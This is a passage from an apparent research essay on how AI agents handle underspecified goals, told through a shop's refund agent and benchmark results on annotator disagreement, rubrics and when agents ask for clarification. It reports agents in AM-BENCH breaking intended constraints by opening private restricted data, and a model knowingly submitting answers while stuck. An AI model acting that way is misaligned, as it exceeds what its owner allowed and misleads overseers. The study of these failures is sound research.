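Feedback from a person or a program can convey the owner's intention only if somebody who knew that intention put it there. If the owner wrote a test suite with late regular customers in mind, an agent in a fully automated loop could learn her intention from the tests it failed. Over-optimisation is a separate problem that can occur even when the goal is perfectly clear.

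### When annotators split 60 to 40

Suppose the shop hires annotators to label late returns by regular customers, and 60 percent of the annotators favour refusal. Developers commonly train on the majority label. If a large panel votes on each of the 20 disputed cases, all 20 will be labelled as refusals, and the training data won't show that 40 percent of the annotators disagreed. With only five randomly chosen annotators per case, the majority will favour approval about 32 percent of the time. The agent then trains on roughly 14 refusals and 6 approvals, although the customers were in much the same position and the labels differ only because of which annotators were chosen.

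With the large panel, the agent learns to refuse all 1,000 such customers a month. If the owner meant the flexible reading, all of those refusals are wrong. But testing the agent on a held-out set labelled by the same panel would show them all as correct, because the vote measured what most annotators would do in the owner's place.

Keeping the individual votes preserves the disagreement but doesn't settle it. A standard reward model sets the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B at 1/(1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)), where r is an answer's reward. When fitted to a 60/40 split, it gives the two answers rewards that differ by log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. Training on majority labels instead makes the difference much larger, because the data then look unanimous. In either case, an agent trained only to maximize reward would choose refusal every time, because refusal has the higher reward.

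Real reward models are less sensitive to disagreement than this formula suggests. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, studied two collections of chatbot answers in which several people had compared each pair. Annotators disagreed about which answer was better in 39 percent of pairs in one collection and 24 percent in the other. A reward model trained on combined scores put the two answers 1.57 points apart on a five-point scale when annotators agreed, and still 1.34 points apart when they strongly preferred opposite answers. Training on every individual label instead didn't solve the problem.

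The researchers also read samples of the disagreements. Underspecified requests contributed to 20 percent of the disagreements in one sample and 22 percent in the other. For instance, someone asked a chatbot to pretend to be a database server. One answer described what such a server does, and the other displayed a command prompt and waited for input. Annotators who disagree about these answers are not necessarily mistaken. Most of the other disagreements involved matters of taste, such as length and format. Errors in the answers contributed to only 14 and 24 percent of the disagreements in the two samples.

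*Diverging Preferences* proposes a reward model that predicts a range of opinions instead of a single score, which made it better at telling contested pairs from agreed ones. The shop could use something similar to find cases for the owner to decide, but not to decide them itself. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) illustrates the difference with social media posts on the border between hateful and merely offensive. Majority labels, labels that recorded the split, and a separate prediction for each annotator all failed to restore accuracy on these posts, although one of the models did become suitably uncertain about them. When two annotators chose different labels, 73 percent of the time they had highlighted much the same words, so they had seen the same evidence but disagreed about where offensive becomes hateful.

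### When the owner hasn't decided

So far we have assumed that the owner had a settled intention that nobody wrote down. But she may never have thought about late regular customers until she saw one. In that case, Bayes' rule can't identify the true reading, because neither reading is true yet.

Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024), in *Who Validates the Validators?*, watched this happen with nine practitioners who use LLMs in their work. The practitioners tried EvalGen, a tool that works roughly as follows:

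1. An LLM suggests criteria for good output, which the user can edit.
2. A second LLM writes several automatic checks for each criterion, some as code and some as prompts for an LLM judge.
3. Meanwhile the user marks outputs as good or bad.
4. The tool keeps the checks that best match the user's marks and reports how well they match.

The task was to extract the names of people, companies and other entities from 100 tweets. Five of the nine participants wanted to add criteria after seeing new kinds of bad output, and the same five reinterpreted criteria they already had. Two of them, for example, first rejected any output that contained something other than a proper noun, then decided to accept outputs in which most items were proper nouns. Shankar and colleagues called this criteria drift, the term that the nugget-annotation paper later used for changes in annotators' standards.

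People need criteria before they can grade outputs, but they discover those criteria by grading. One study participant noticed that some outputs contained "#Nike" and others "Nike", and had to decide whether a name taken from a hashtag was acceptable. "I think it's hard to know until you see it," the participant said. Another gave bad marks to outputs that seemed fine, to stay consistent with earlier marks, so a program learning from those marks would have learned a rule the participant no longer held.

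The hashtags were also a real example of indistinguishable intentions. All nine participants had a criterion against hashtags in the output. One meant that the tool shouldn't extract "Nike" from "#Nike" at all, while another wanted "Nike" without the symbol. EvalGen gave both the same check, which looked for the "#" character. That check did what the second participant wanted but not what the first wanted. A more capable LLM reading the same criterion would have faced the same ambiguity.

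This was a small study with sessions of about an hour, and most participants worked on a task the researchers supplied. They had no customers waiting for the results, so they resembled hired annotators more than task owners, who might start with firmer views.

Later studies have found that people judging work in their own field change their standards. Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025), in *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, had 63 researchers at Duke University rate research ideas in two rounds, typically about three weeks apart. One idea was repeated in the second round without warning the researchers. Its average rating rose by 0.44 points out of 10, which could easily be chance, but individual ratings changed considerably. Their consistency was 0.59, where 1 is perfect. A person's rating would have to change by about 4.4 points before anyone could be confident that they had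 changed their mind. The researchers weighted originality, feasibility and other qualities fairly similarly in both rounds, so they seem to have kept their priorities but applied them unevenly.

Between rounds, the researchers tuned an LLM evaluator to the first set of ratings and used it to choose the AI-generated ideas for the second. Tuning made the evaluator match the first ratings more closely, but the new AI ideas were no better than the old ones after the researchers corrected for the change in how people rated the repeated idea. The shift in the average is so uncertain that this is weak evidence that standards moved in one direction. It is better evidence that a single round of ratings is an unstable target for tuning.

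The agent's output may also influence the standard reviewers use to judge it. *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024) compared the criteria that experts, lay users and LLMs proposed before and after they saw outputs. The three groups' criteria became more alike afterwards, often because they had all adopted features of the outputs. Experts who had first asked for clinical precision added encouragement to their lists after reading encouraging answers. They may have learned something from those answers, but if the refund agent always apologises at length, its reviewers could come to expect apologies.

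Working through the 20 late returns makes an undecided owner choose a policy. She then needs to write it down and relabel the earlier cases, because averaging the labels she gave while deciding would produce a policy she never held.

### Agents with part of their instructions missing

Annotators can disagree about a poorly specified task, which alerts someone to the problem, but an agent may simply proceed with incomplete instructions. *AM-BENCH* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) measures what agents do in this situation, using 48 practical tasks such as writing a sales report, setting file permissions and scheduling a meeting. Of these, 28 were adapted from Terminal-Bench 2.0 and 20 from Harness-Bench. Each task has one complete version and six incomplete ones, in which the goal, the context or the constraints are either ambiguous or missing.

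In one task, the agent must count the lines in a file. In the version with an ambiguous goal, it must instead pick "a suitable summary" of the file. The version with a missing goal gives the file's location and some restrictions, but no job to do. In the sales task, the complete request identifies the authoritative data. The version with ambiguous context refers only to "available task sources", and the one with missing context also leaves out how to submit the report.

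The researchers ran five models in each of four harnesses, three times on every version of every task, for a total of 20,160 runs, or 2,880 for each row of the table. A run is complete if it produced the required result by the required steps, and compliant if it broke none of the intended constraints. Success requires both. The last column gives average token use, in thousands.

| Instructions | Complete | Compliant | Success | Tokens |
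|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full information | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% | 107 |
| Goal ambiguous | 25.9% | 94.3% | 25.0% | 127 |
| Goal missing | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% | 120 |
| Context ambiguous | 30.4% | 91.7% | 27.8% | 181 |
| Context missing | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% | 166 |
| Constraints ambiguous | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% | 126 |
| Constraints missing | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% | 138 |

The gaps caused different kinds of failure. Without a clear goal, most runs obeyed the constraints but left the work unfinished. Runs with unclear context were the most expensive, probably because agents had to find and compare possible sources. Without constraints, agents finished the work as often as they did with full information, but every finished run broke a rule.

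That zero should be interpreted with caution because the scoring program checks the same constraints in all seven versions, including those the agent never received. An agent could still have passed by finishing the job without opening the restricted material, which it didn't need. But the benchmark made this unlikely, as the scheduling task, one of its published examples, shows. In the complete version, the request forbids access to protected profiles and validation packets, and the tool descriptions warn that these contain private data and aren't needed. The version with missing constraints removes the ban and the warnings, and tells the agent to "use any readiness or validation material that appears useful" before finishing.

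An agent that follows that sentence fails. The directions for drafting the variants permit such hints, so other tasks probably contain them too. The 0.0 percent therefore shows that agents did not infer a prohibition that the request no longer stated and partly contradicted, not that they are reckless. A conscientious contractor given the same request might well have opened the files.

The result for ambiguous constraints is slightly stronger evidence about the agents. More than half of the runs with ambiguous constraints broke the intended rules. In the scheduling task, the ambiguous version kept a ban on clearly secret material but described the restricted tools as part of preparing the submission. The 12.5 percent for missing goals mostly measures guessing. An agent that stopped to ask received no reply, and its run usually counted as a failure even though asking was sensible.

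Huang and colleagues didn't put these agents in an improvement loop, but their results suggest that feedback in one could miss the violations. A verifier that checked only the finished work would score the runs without stated constraints at 77.5 percent, slightly higher than the runs with full information. An LLM judge or hired annotator given only the agent's request would find no broken rule. The benchmark's scoring program caught every violation because its designers had written the intended constraints into it.

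The guesses also varied between runs, which the averages don't show. With full information, 85 percent of the combinations of task, model and harness succeeded at least once in three runs, and 67 percent succeeded all three times. With an ambiguous goal, the figures were 40 and 11 percent. If the refund agent guesses this inconsistently, two customers with identical claims could get different answers.

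The two models that did best with complete instructions, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna, came fourth and fifth of the five models on average across the six information gaps. The harness's effect was also hard to predict. Switching from OpenClaw to NullClaw raised DeepSeek V4 Pro's average success by 8.6 points and lowered GPT-5.6 Sol's by 8.1. A shop that chooses a model and harness using well-specified benchmarks may therefore choose badly for a vague task like "approve fair requests quickly".

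Some gaps in a task description leave no sign that anything is missing. Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *LHAW*, removed details from office tasks and ran agents on the 233 results. Agents never succeeded on 146 of them, had mixed results on 54, and reliably worked out the missing detail in 15. The other 18 had become different tasks that still made sense. For example, if someone wants a list of users aged 18 to 34 but asks only for "all users", an agent can follow the request exactly and still deliver the wrong list. The researchers favoured removing details that were important and hard to guess, so 15 in 233 understates how often agents can fill an ordinary gap. They also found that vague wording such as "the file" could be worse than leaving the detail out, because agents were more likely to make a confident wrong assumption.

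### What models infer correctly

People don't write down everything they want in a prompt, but models often meet requirements that were left out. In *What Prompts Don't Say*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) collected 60 plausible requirements for three tasks: explaining code, advising travellers and describing products. They then left different requirements out of the prompt. In 41.1 percent of cases, the model met the unstated requirement at least 98 percent of the time. That share was highest for format requirements, such as starting with a summary, at 70.7 percent. It was 22.9 percent for requirements that apply only under certain conditions, such as warning a traveller about the weather.

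Giving late regular customers some grace is a conditional requirement, the kind that models guess worst. It is also harder to guess than most of the requirements in this experiment, because the researchers chose ones that many developers would share. Current models should guess more requirements correctly than the models tested, the best of which was o3-mini. But better general knowledge can only improve their guesses about what shops usually want.

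Correct guesses about unstated requirements were also unstable. When a model was replaced by a newer version, accuracy fell by more than 20 points on 5.9 percent of unstated requirements, almost twice the share for stated ones. One update of GPT-4o made its answers to the same prompts 48 percent less likely to be easy to skim. A shop could therefore lose a behaviour it relied on without changing its instructions.

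Stating every requirement doesn't solve the problem either. As Yang and colleagues put more requirements into one prompt, accuracy on the stated ones fell by up to 19 percent, most sharply for the smaller model. Their automatic method, which tested which requirements the model already met and stated only the others, raised accuracy by 4.8 percent on average with shorter prompts. However, the method started from a list of requirements that people had approved, so it can't discover something the owner wants that isn't on the list.

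### What written rubrics add

A rubric breaks a vague standard into separate questions that a judge can answer yes or no. For the refund agent, one question might be "Did the agent check how long the customer has been with the shop?" In *RubricBench*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave LLM judges 1,147 pairs of answers, many chosen because the worse answer looked more impressive. The judges picked the better answer more often when they first wrote their own rubric, and much more often when they received one that people had written.

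| Judge | No rubric | Its own rubric | Human rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 40.2% | 46.7% | 73.4% |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5% | 54.6% | 82.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.3% | 60.4% | 82.5% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 56.9% | 59.3% | 84.2% |

Having a model write more rubrics or revise them repeatedly barely changed its accuracy. But Gemini 3 Flash reached 75.4 percent with two items from the human rubrics and 85.3 percent with eight.

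In one underspecified task, a user asked what the savings would be on 120,000 over 30 years but gave no interest rate. The human rubric required the answer to point this out and ask for the rate, while the model's rubric checked the arithmetic. Using the model's rubric, the judge preferred an answer that invented a 3 percent rate over one that asked for the real rate. An automated loop using such a judge would train its agent not to ask for missing information.

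The human annotators wrote their rubrics from the instruction alone, so they had no more information than the models. Two annotators worked on each rubric separately, and a senior reviewer then kept what they agreed on and removed anything subjective or ambiguous. The remaining items were things that most competent people would expect, and annotators were evidently better than models at identifying these. The procedure would have deleted any item on which expectations differ, as they do about late returns, so this result doesn't contradict the argument about hired annotators.

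LLMs are better at suggesting criteria than at choosing among them. In *The Coverage Selection Gap*, Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs (2026) generated criteria for reviewing documents in company takeovers, a job for which senior specialists had already written rubrics. For each of four test tasks, their system produced between 336 and 478 candidate criteria, which together covered 87.6 percent of the specialists' items. When the system had to pick the 60 most useful without seeing the specialists' rubric, its choices covered only 34.9 percent. Someone choosing 60 with the rubric in view could have covered the full 87.6 percent.

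The exact gap is uncertain because there were only four tasks, the same model wrote the criteria and decided which ones matched, and the crude ranking method simply favoured criteria that resembled many others. Still, the result suggests that a model could list many situations that "fair" might have to cover, and the shop's owner could mark the ones she cares about, which would be much easier than thinking of them all herself.

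Even a rubric from the owner can contain the same gap as the original task. *RubricArmor* (2026) describes wrong answers that pass because a rubric omits an essential criterion or states it too loosely. A judge may also fail to apply the rubric it is given. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reversed the meaning of criteria for medical answers without changing the answers. A judge that followed the criteria should have reversed every verdict, but the judge tested did so for only 16.8 percent of the answers from one model and 32.2 percent of those from another. The shop should test its judge in the same way, by changing "regular customers get a week's grace" to "no customer gets any grace" and checking that the verdicts on late returns change.

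### What early examples expose

If people discover their criteria by grading, the owner should grade some real decisions before anyone builds the loop. Two participants in Shankar and colleagues' study graded outputs before choosing criteria. Both found it useful, and one found rules that weren't in the prompt. Another participant, who had started with the criteria, said the tool should make everyone look at 20 examples first. These are opinions, and the study didn't measure whether grading first led to better criteria. The two who graded first also kept revising their criteria later.

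An owner who reviews twenty random examples will still miss most rare gaps. If a group makes up 1 percent of requests, the owner has only an 18 percent chance of seeing a case from it.

The shop owner can use her time better by reviewing cases where plausible readings of the refund policy lead to different decisions. A model could draft several versions of the policy, and the shop could run the agent on last month's requests under each one. Most decisions would be the same under every version. The owner would look only at those that changed, perhaps five from each group of similar cases, and write a rule for each group. Half an hour of this could resolve more of the policy's ambiguity than thousands of labels from people who don't know what she wants.

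The method can find only the questions on which the drafts disagree. If every draft assumes that the person returning an item also bought it, the owner won't be asked about gifts, and the agent will keep guessing in those cases until somebody complains.

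## When an agent should stop and ask

Some gaps in the refund policy will turn up only when a real case isn't covered, however carefully the shop's owner prepares. The agent can then guess or stop and ask. In early 2026, even leading models were bad at choosing between the two. Newer models are much better, but researchers have mostly tested them with simulated people whose answers are instant, free and correct.

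### What a question is worth

Asking is worthwhile when the expected loss from guessing exceeds the cost of the question:

p × L > c,

where p is the chance that the guess is wrong, L is the loss if it is, and c is the cost of asking.

Suppose a regular customer returns a coat two days late. About 70 percent of shops would refuse the return, so an agent that refuses has a 30 percent chance of being wrong. A wrong decision costs the shop $40 on average, and a question costs $3 in the manager's time and the customer's wait. The expected loss from guessing is 0.3 × $40 = $12, so the agent should ask. If it were 95 percent sure, the expected loss would be $2 and it should go ahead. The break-even point is a 7.5 percent chance of error.

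This assumes that the manager knows the answer. If she could settle only half of such questions, asking would save $6 on average instead of $12. An answer that also settles later cases is worth more. A possible $5 mistake doesn't justify a $3 question for a single request, since the expected loss is only $1.50. But the shop gets about 1,000 late requests from regular customers a month, and one answer could cover them all.

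Pu and colleagues list three drawbacks of asking a question: it interrupts someone's work, the agent has to wait for an answer, and people lose trust in an agent that asks too often. They measure the benefits separately and leave weighing them against the drawbacks for later work.

The hardest number to estimate is p. An agent that hasn't noticed a gap effectively sets p to zero, so no question seems worth asking.

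### How HiL-Bench tests asking

Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark) Do Agents Know When to Ask for Help?*, tested whether agents notice such gaps. Their benchmark, which the data company Scale AI released in April 2026, has 150 software tasks and 150 database tasks. People edited each task to create three to five gaps, 1,131 in all, of three kinds:

- Missing information (42 percent). A question asks for the number of "quick pit stops" in motor races, but nothing defines "quick".
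- Ambiguous requests (36 percent). A request covers "countries in the Middle East", and people draw up that list differently.
- Contradictions (22 percent). A request asks for statistics on northern California schools but names schools in southern California.

In Trinh and colleagues' tasks, an agent can't find or easily guess the missing information, and it fails unless it fills every gap. They kept a task only if models almost never solved it without asking and at least one model usually solved it when given all the missing information.

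Most of the gaps become visible only once the agent starts working. By asking questions, Claude Opus 4.6 resolved 61 percent of the gaps in the database tasks when it could inspect the databases, compared with 11 percent when it had only the task description. An agent that asks all its questions before starting will therefore miss most of the gaps.

The benchmark scores questions on precision, the share that address a real gap, and recall, the share of gaps that the agent resolves. Its main score, Ask-F1, is the harmonic mean of the two:

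Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

The harmonic mean of precision and recall is low if either one is low. Suppose an agent asks 50 questions about a task with five gaps and finds four of them. Its recall is 80 percent, but its precision is 8 percent, so it scores 14.5 percent.

In the table, a model solves a task if at least one of three attempts succeeds.

| Model | Solved with full information | Solved when it had to ask | Recall | Precision | Ask-F1 |
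|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Database tasks** | | | | | |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 14.0% | 55.3% | 22.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 22.7% | 54.3% | 32.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 59.2% | 35.6% | 44.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 61.2% | 54.3% | 57.5% |
| **Software tasks** | | | | | |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 67.3% | 2.0% | 23.5% | 56.5% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 67.3% | 1.3% | 27.0% | 52.3% | 35.6% |
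| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.7% | 5.3% | 36.2% | 47.5% | 41.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 69.1% | 9.4% | 34.6% | 26.3% | 29.9% |

(The paper's text gives the best results with asking as 38 percent on database tasks and 12 percent on software tasks, slightly different from its table.)

The drops are large, but all-or-nothing scoring accounts for some of their size. An agent with a 61 percent chance of resolving each of four gaps will resolve all four in only 14 percent of attempts, and it will do so at least once in three attempts 36 percent of the time. Opus 4.6's score of 39.3 percent on database tasks is about what we would expect from its recall.

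The models also failed in different ways. The GPT models asked only one or two questions per task and usually built on a wrong assumption without noticing it. Gemini asked 6.6 questions per database task, many of them too broad. Claude sometimes recognised that it was stuck and submitted an answer anyway. In runs where it had no way to ask, this happened in nine of the 20 database failures (45 percent) that the researchers classed as "alignment" failures. With the asking tool available, it happened in eight of 20.

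The "human" in these tests is a language model, Llama-3.3-70B. It compares each question with a list of the task's gaps and returns either the stored answer or the words "irrelevant question". In a check against human labels, it recognised 91 percent of the relevant questions, so it sometimes rejected a question it should have answered. Unlike a real person, it doesn't get tired, forget the policy or answer "it depends". The benchmark also requires every gap to have a single correct answer, so it doesn't test cases where the task's owner hasn't decided what they want.

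### Newer models and different harnesses

Models have improved quickly since April. In the paper's later results, GPT-5.5 solved 29 percent of all tasks when it had to ask, compared with 9 percent for GPT-5.4. By December 2026, Muse Wonder 1.0 led the ranking on Scale Labs' *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* page with 79.7, followed by Claude Fable 5.2 with 77.3, while GPT 6 Astra had 65.3. Claude Opus 4.6 has 38.3 on that page but 24 percent in the paper, so the scores aren't directly comparable. Within the ranking, Fable 5.2 has twice the score of Opus 4.6. Failing to ask now looks much more like a weakness of particular models than a limit of the technology.

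The harness also affects how often an agent asks and how many tasks it solves. In *HiL-Dynamics*, Trinh, Luu and colleagues (2026) tested commercial coding agents on the same kind of tasks in May. With its standard settings, Codex running GPT-5.5 solved 7 percent. They then added a tool for asking questions and instructions that it "MUST ask" and would fail the task if it didn't. Codex's average rose from 0.5 questions to 4.7, and it solved 53 percent of the tasks. Similar changes raised the share solved by Claude Code, running Opus 4.7, only from 3 to 15 percent. Claude Code responded better to a rule against inferring answers from existing code, but that rule made no difference to Codex.

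Some of these harnesses discouraged or blocked questions once the agent moved from planning to writing code. This is a problem if most gaps appear after the work has started. A developer can fix it without changing the model, but has to test the new instructions on the harness that will use them.

### Training a model to ask

Trinh and colleagues also trained Qwen3 32B, an open model, to ask better questions, with a separate training run on 120 tasks from each field. The model earned 0.3 points for a question that addressed a gap and lost 0.1 for an irrelevant or repeated one. It also earned a final reward from 0 to 1, equal to the share of gaps it had found. None of these rewards depended on whether the finished work was correct.

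With these numbers, a question that hits a new gap in a task with four gaps earns 0.3 + 0.25 = 0.55 points. Asking therefore increases the expected reward if the chance of a hit is above 0.1/0.65, or about 15 percent. A company whose experts are expensive could raise the penalty for a miss to get an agent that asks less.

The *HiL Bench* paper reports results on 30 unseen database tasks and 30 unseen software tasks. On database tasks, Ask-F1 rose from 18 to 46 percent and the share of tasks solved rose from 11 to 24 percent. On software tasks, Ask-F1 rose from 4 to 21 percent and the share solved rose from 1 to 7 percent. Some of the skill carried over between fields. The model trained only on software tasks had an Ask-F1 of about 30 percent on database tasks, and the one trained only on database tasks had about 12 percent on software tasks.

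The improvement in the model's questions is a stronger result than the rise in tasks solved from 1 to 7 percent, which amounts to about two more of the 30 tasks. The transfer between task sets suggests that the model learned something general about noticing gaps, but the gaps in both sets were built to the same rules, and the same simulated person answered the questions.

A model can ask for help often without judging well when it needs it. The Decoder's *AI models would rather guess than ask for help, researchers find* describes ProactiveBench, which gives models pictures they can't interpret without help, such as an object hidden behind a block. When the researchers replaced the sensible requests with useless ones, such as rewinding the video when the task was to interpret a sketch, the models that had seemed good at asking for help chose them just as readily. One model's request rate rose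 from 37 to 49 percent after the change. The researchers then trained two small models with a higher reward for a correct answer than for a request, so that asking was the better choice only when the model was stuck. Both outperformed all 22 models in the original test.

### Which questions help

Even a well-timed question can be useless if the person doesn't know the answer or the answer wouldn't change the work. *Asking What Matters* (Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig, 2026) studied both problems in bug reports for open-source software. The researchers removed different kinds of information from the reports and gave 700 of the shortened versions to a coding agent. Its success rate fell from 43.8 percent with the full reports to 23.7 percent.

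Shapley values measure how much each kind of information contributed to predicted success by averaging its effect across the possible combinations of the other kinds. Error messages and other details of the failure scored highest, at 0.183, followed by guidance on how to make the repair, at 0.098, and a description of what the software should do instead, at 0.057. An error message often names the file and line where the program failed, which saves the agent a long search. The margins of error overlap, so the order is tentative.

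The refund agent might need different help from an agent that fixes bugs. A bug report usually has a fairly clear purpose, and the agent needs help finding the fault. The refund agent can find the order easily but doesn't know what the shop considers fair.

The researchers counted a question as answerable if the full report contained the answer and the shortened one didn't. Answerable questions tended to concern things a user could observe. For example, a user can give the web address in an error message but probably not which part of the internal error handling failed. "Can you provide more details?" is easy to answer but gives the user no idea which details would help. The full report is only a rough guide to what its writer knew, and a language model judged which questions the report answered.

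The refund agent should ask similarly specific questions, such as "How many days late may a regular customer return a coat?", which the manager can answer in one line. If it asked "What does fair mean?", she would probably give another vague answer. Asking her what the courier's computer recorded at the depot would be pointless, since she has no access to it.

Extra questions often didn't help the coding agent, and sometimes made its results worse by filling its instructions with irrelevant material. Vijayvargiya and colleagues therefore trained a small model to ask relevant, answerable questions without repeating itself. With this model's questions, the agent solved 36.8 percent of the shortened reports, which was 88 percent of its success rate with the full reports. The agent did equally well with GPT-5's questions, but GPT-5 asked an average of 5.1 questions, compared with 3.0 for the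 small model.

All of those questions came before the agent began work. Asking up front may suit bug reports, which often lack the same few details, but HiL-Bench suggests it would work badly where the agent can find the gaps only by searching a database. A sensible agent would first look up what it can, then ask about the rest.

*LHAW*, the earlier experiment on office and software tasks with details removed, also measured how much agents gained from asking questions. On one set of tasks involving many software tools, Claude Opus 4.5 solved 60.5 percent with one detail missing, and 73.7 percent when it could question a simulated user. With two details missing, it solved 38.7 percent without asking and 80.6 percent when it could ask. Four of the five models tested did better with two details missing than with one, provided they could ask. This may be because a larger gap is easier to notice,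 though the two groups also contained different tasks. Pu and colleagues divided each model's improvement by the number of questions it asked. GPT-5.2 asked too many and the Gemini models too few, so telling every agent to ask more would suit some but annoy the users of others.

### Why agents seldom ask about constraints

The AM-BENCH experiments, which gave agents incomplete instructions, recorded when the agents asked for clarification but never answered them. Huang and colleagues estimated what answers would have achieved. Let C be 1 if the agent asked during a run and 0 if it didn't, let J be 1 if the run succeeded and 0 if it failed, and let F be the success rate of the same model and harness on the same task with full instructions. The estimated gain is the average of

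C × (F − J)

over all runs. Only runs in which the agent asked can contribute.

| Problem with the instructions | Runs in which the agent asked | Estimated gain in success |
|---|---|---|
| Goal ambiguous | 13.2% | 6.6 points |
| Goal missing | 31.8% | 24.1 points |
| Context ambiguous | 11.7% | 6.6 points |
| Context missing | 15.6% | 9.6 points |
| Constraints ambiguous | 5.8% | 3.1 points |
| Constraints missing | 4.9% | 3.2 points |

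The gain for missing constraints is small because agents asked about them in only 4.9 percent of runs. The estimate raises success in those runs from zero to 64.8 percent, which adds 3.2 points across all runs with missing constraints. The method also tends to overstate the gain, since it assumes that one question, however narrow, would get the agent everything the full instructions contained.

Agents probably seldom ask about constraints because nothing in the work forces them to. An agent without a goal doesn't know what to produce, and one without the name of the right file has to search and may find three candidates. But an agent that doesn't know a folder is off limits can open it, use what it finds and finish the job without any error message to make it doubt what it is doing. This explanation fits the earlier finding that missing constraints didn't lower the completion rate. Huang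 and colleagues didn't test it, however, and the scheduling request described earlier encouraged agents to use the restricted material.

If this is right, telling agents to ask when they are unsure won't help much with constraints, because agents aren't unsure about them. Huang and colleagues advise users to state at the start which data an agent may use and which actions need approval. They also advise harness developers not to treat an agent's ability to do something as evidence that it has permission. They haven't tested either recommendation.

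The control code could enforce some of these limits. For example, it could require staff approval before the refund agent pays into any account other than the one the customer paid from. If one in 50 such payments is wrong and each mistake costs $1,000, the expected loss is $20 per payment, far more than the $3 it costs to ask. The check would work even if the agent had no doubts.

AM-BENCH also found large differences between harnesses in how often agents asked. When instructions were incomplete, agents asked in 26.6 percent of runs with the NullClaw harness and in 8.5 to 10.7 percent with the other three. When the context was ambiguous, DeepSeek V4 Pro asked in 63.9 percent of runs with NullClaw and 1.4 percent with OpenClaw.

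### Keeping the answers

HiL-Bench and AM-BENCH treat each task separately, so they don't test whether an agent would use an answer sensibly in later tasks. In practice, that reuse may account for much of the value of asking. ARIA saves experts' replies as dated rules. The refund agent could do the same, but it would first have to work out which other cases each reply covers.

Suppose the agent asks about the late coat and the manager replies "yes, approve it". She may mean that regular customers get two extra days, or she may be making an exception because the shop first sent this customer the wrong size. If the agent turns the exception into a general rule, it could change 1,000 decisions a month, and each wrong one would cost $40.

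The agent can avoid most of this trouble by asking about the scope at the same time: "Should I approve this, and should I do the same for every regular customer who is up to two days late?" The manager needs only a few more seconds to answer. The agent should then save the rule with its conditions, the case that prompted it, the date and the name of whoever answered. Before the rule takes effect, the shop can test it like any other change to the harness.

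An agent should never turn an answer into a general rule when the right answer depends on who is asking. HiL-Bench's "countries in the Middle East" is an example, since analysts may include different countries. If the agent saved one analyst's list as the definition, it would give the wrong figures to an analyst who uses a different list. It should save the list as that analyst's preference and check with other people before using it for them.

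It also matters whether the person who answered had the authority to set a rule. A customer can tell the refund agent whether a parcel arrived or which size she ordered, though the agent may need to verify claims that affect the payment. She can't decide how long the return period is, and neither can a hired reviewer.

When the scope of an answer remains unclear, the agent should apply it only to the case at hand and ask again when a similar case comes up. If the manager gives the same answer two or three times, the agent can propose a rule for her to approve. The extra questions cost the shop a few dollars, while a rule that is too broad could cost it $40 a case until someone notices.

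## The case for and against taking people out of the loop

The refund agent asks the shop's manager how late a regular customer may return a coat because she knows things about the business that the agent doesn't, and because the owner has given her the right to decide how the shop treats its customers. Better models weaken the first reason for asking her, but not the second.

Suppose a future model reads all of the shop's records and predicts the manager's answer correctly 99 percent of the time. Each wrong decision costs $40, so guessing would lose the shop an average of 40 cents per decision, and a $3 question about an individual coat would no longer be worth asking. The shop could probably stop using hired reviewers even sooner, because they know less about the business than the manager does.

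But the $40 figure depends on how much the shop's owner minds losing a regular customer compared with paying for a late return, and next year she may care more about costs. A model might predict that change, but the policy stays the same until she changes it, just as an accountant who knows exactly what a client would sign still needs the signature.

The owner can keep authority over an agent without reviewing every case. She can tell it to use its own judgment on refunds under $50, provided she can find out what it does and withdraw the permission. She could settle everything at the start and then leave if she already knew exactly what she wanted, but Shankar and colleagues found that people often discover their standards only by looking at results.

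### Learning with people or without them

In *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence*, Weston and Foerster (2025) argue that people and AI should improve AI together. Both work at Meta, and Weston also helped develop the Self-Challenging Agents described earlier, so he does not oppose automation in general. They define "co-improvement" as building AI that is good at doing research with people, from choosing a problem to analysing the errors. They want developers to write benchmarks for this skill and train models on it, as developers already do for coding.

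Large advances in AI have often combined new data with new methods, as when the ImageNet collection of labelled pictures and the AlexNet neural network transformed image recognition. Researchers tried many approaches that failed before finding these combinations. Because people and AI are currently good at different things, Weston and Foerster expect the two working together to find the next such advance sooner than AI would alone. They also expect this collaboration to be safer, because people can steer the research at each step, whereas an autonomous system may pursue a badly specified goal.

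Weston and Foerster offer no experiment to support either claim. Their argument about speed also applies only for a limited time, because they expect AI eventually to surpass people at every measurable task and successful co-improvement to produce a system that can improve itself. Once people have no research skill that AI lacks, teamwork no longer has an obvious speed advantage. They still want people to remain a necessary part of decisions, but that claim is about who should decide and doesn't depend on who works faster.

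In "Era of Experience", David Silver and Richard Sutton instead expect agents to learn mainly from their own experience. In passages that Weston and Foerster quote, Silver and Sutton predict that AI systems will design and run experiments by themselves in fields such as medicine and materials science. They acknowledge that this gives people fewer chances to intervene and therefore requires a high level of trust.

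Experience can give an agent knowledge that no reviewer has. The refund agent could track whether the customers it refuses ever buy from the shop again, and after a year it might predict this better than the manager. But someone would still have to decide whether repeat purchases are the right measure. An agent trained on them might treat a customer who is moving abroad less generously than one who lives nearby, which the owner might consider unfair.

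Yang, Xerri and colleagues, who surveyed training methods and sorted them by how much outside data they need, expect supervision to come increasingly from the model itself. That seems likely where a model can check its work more easily than it can do it, but less likely where the missing information is a private fact or a decision that nobody has made.

### Do people make research faster?

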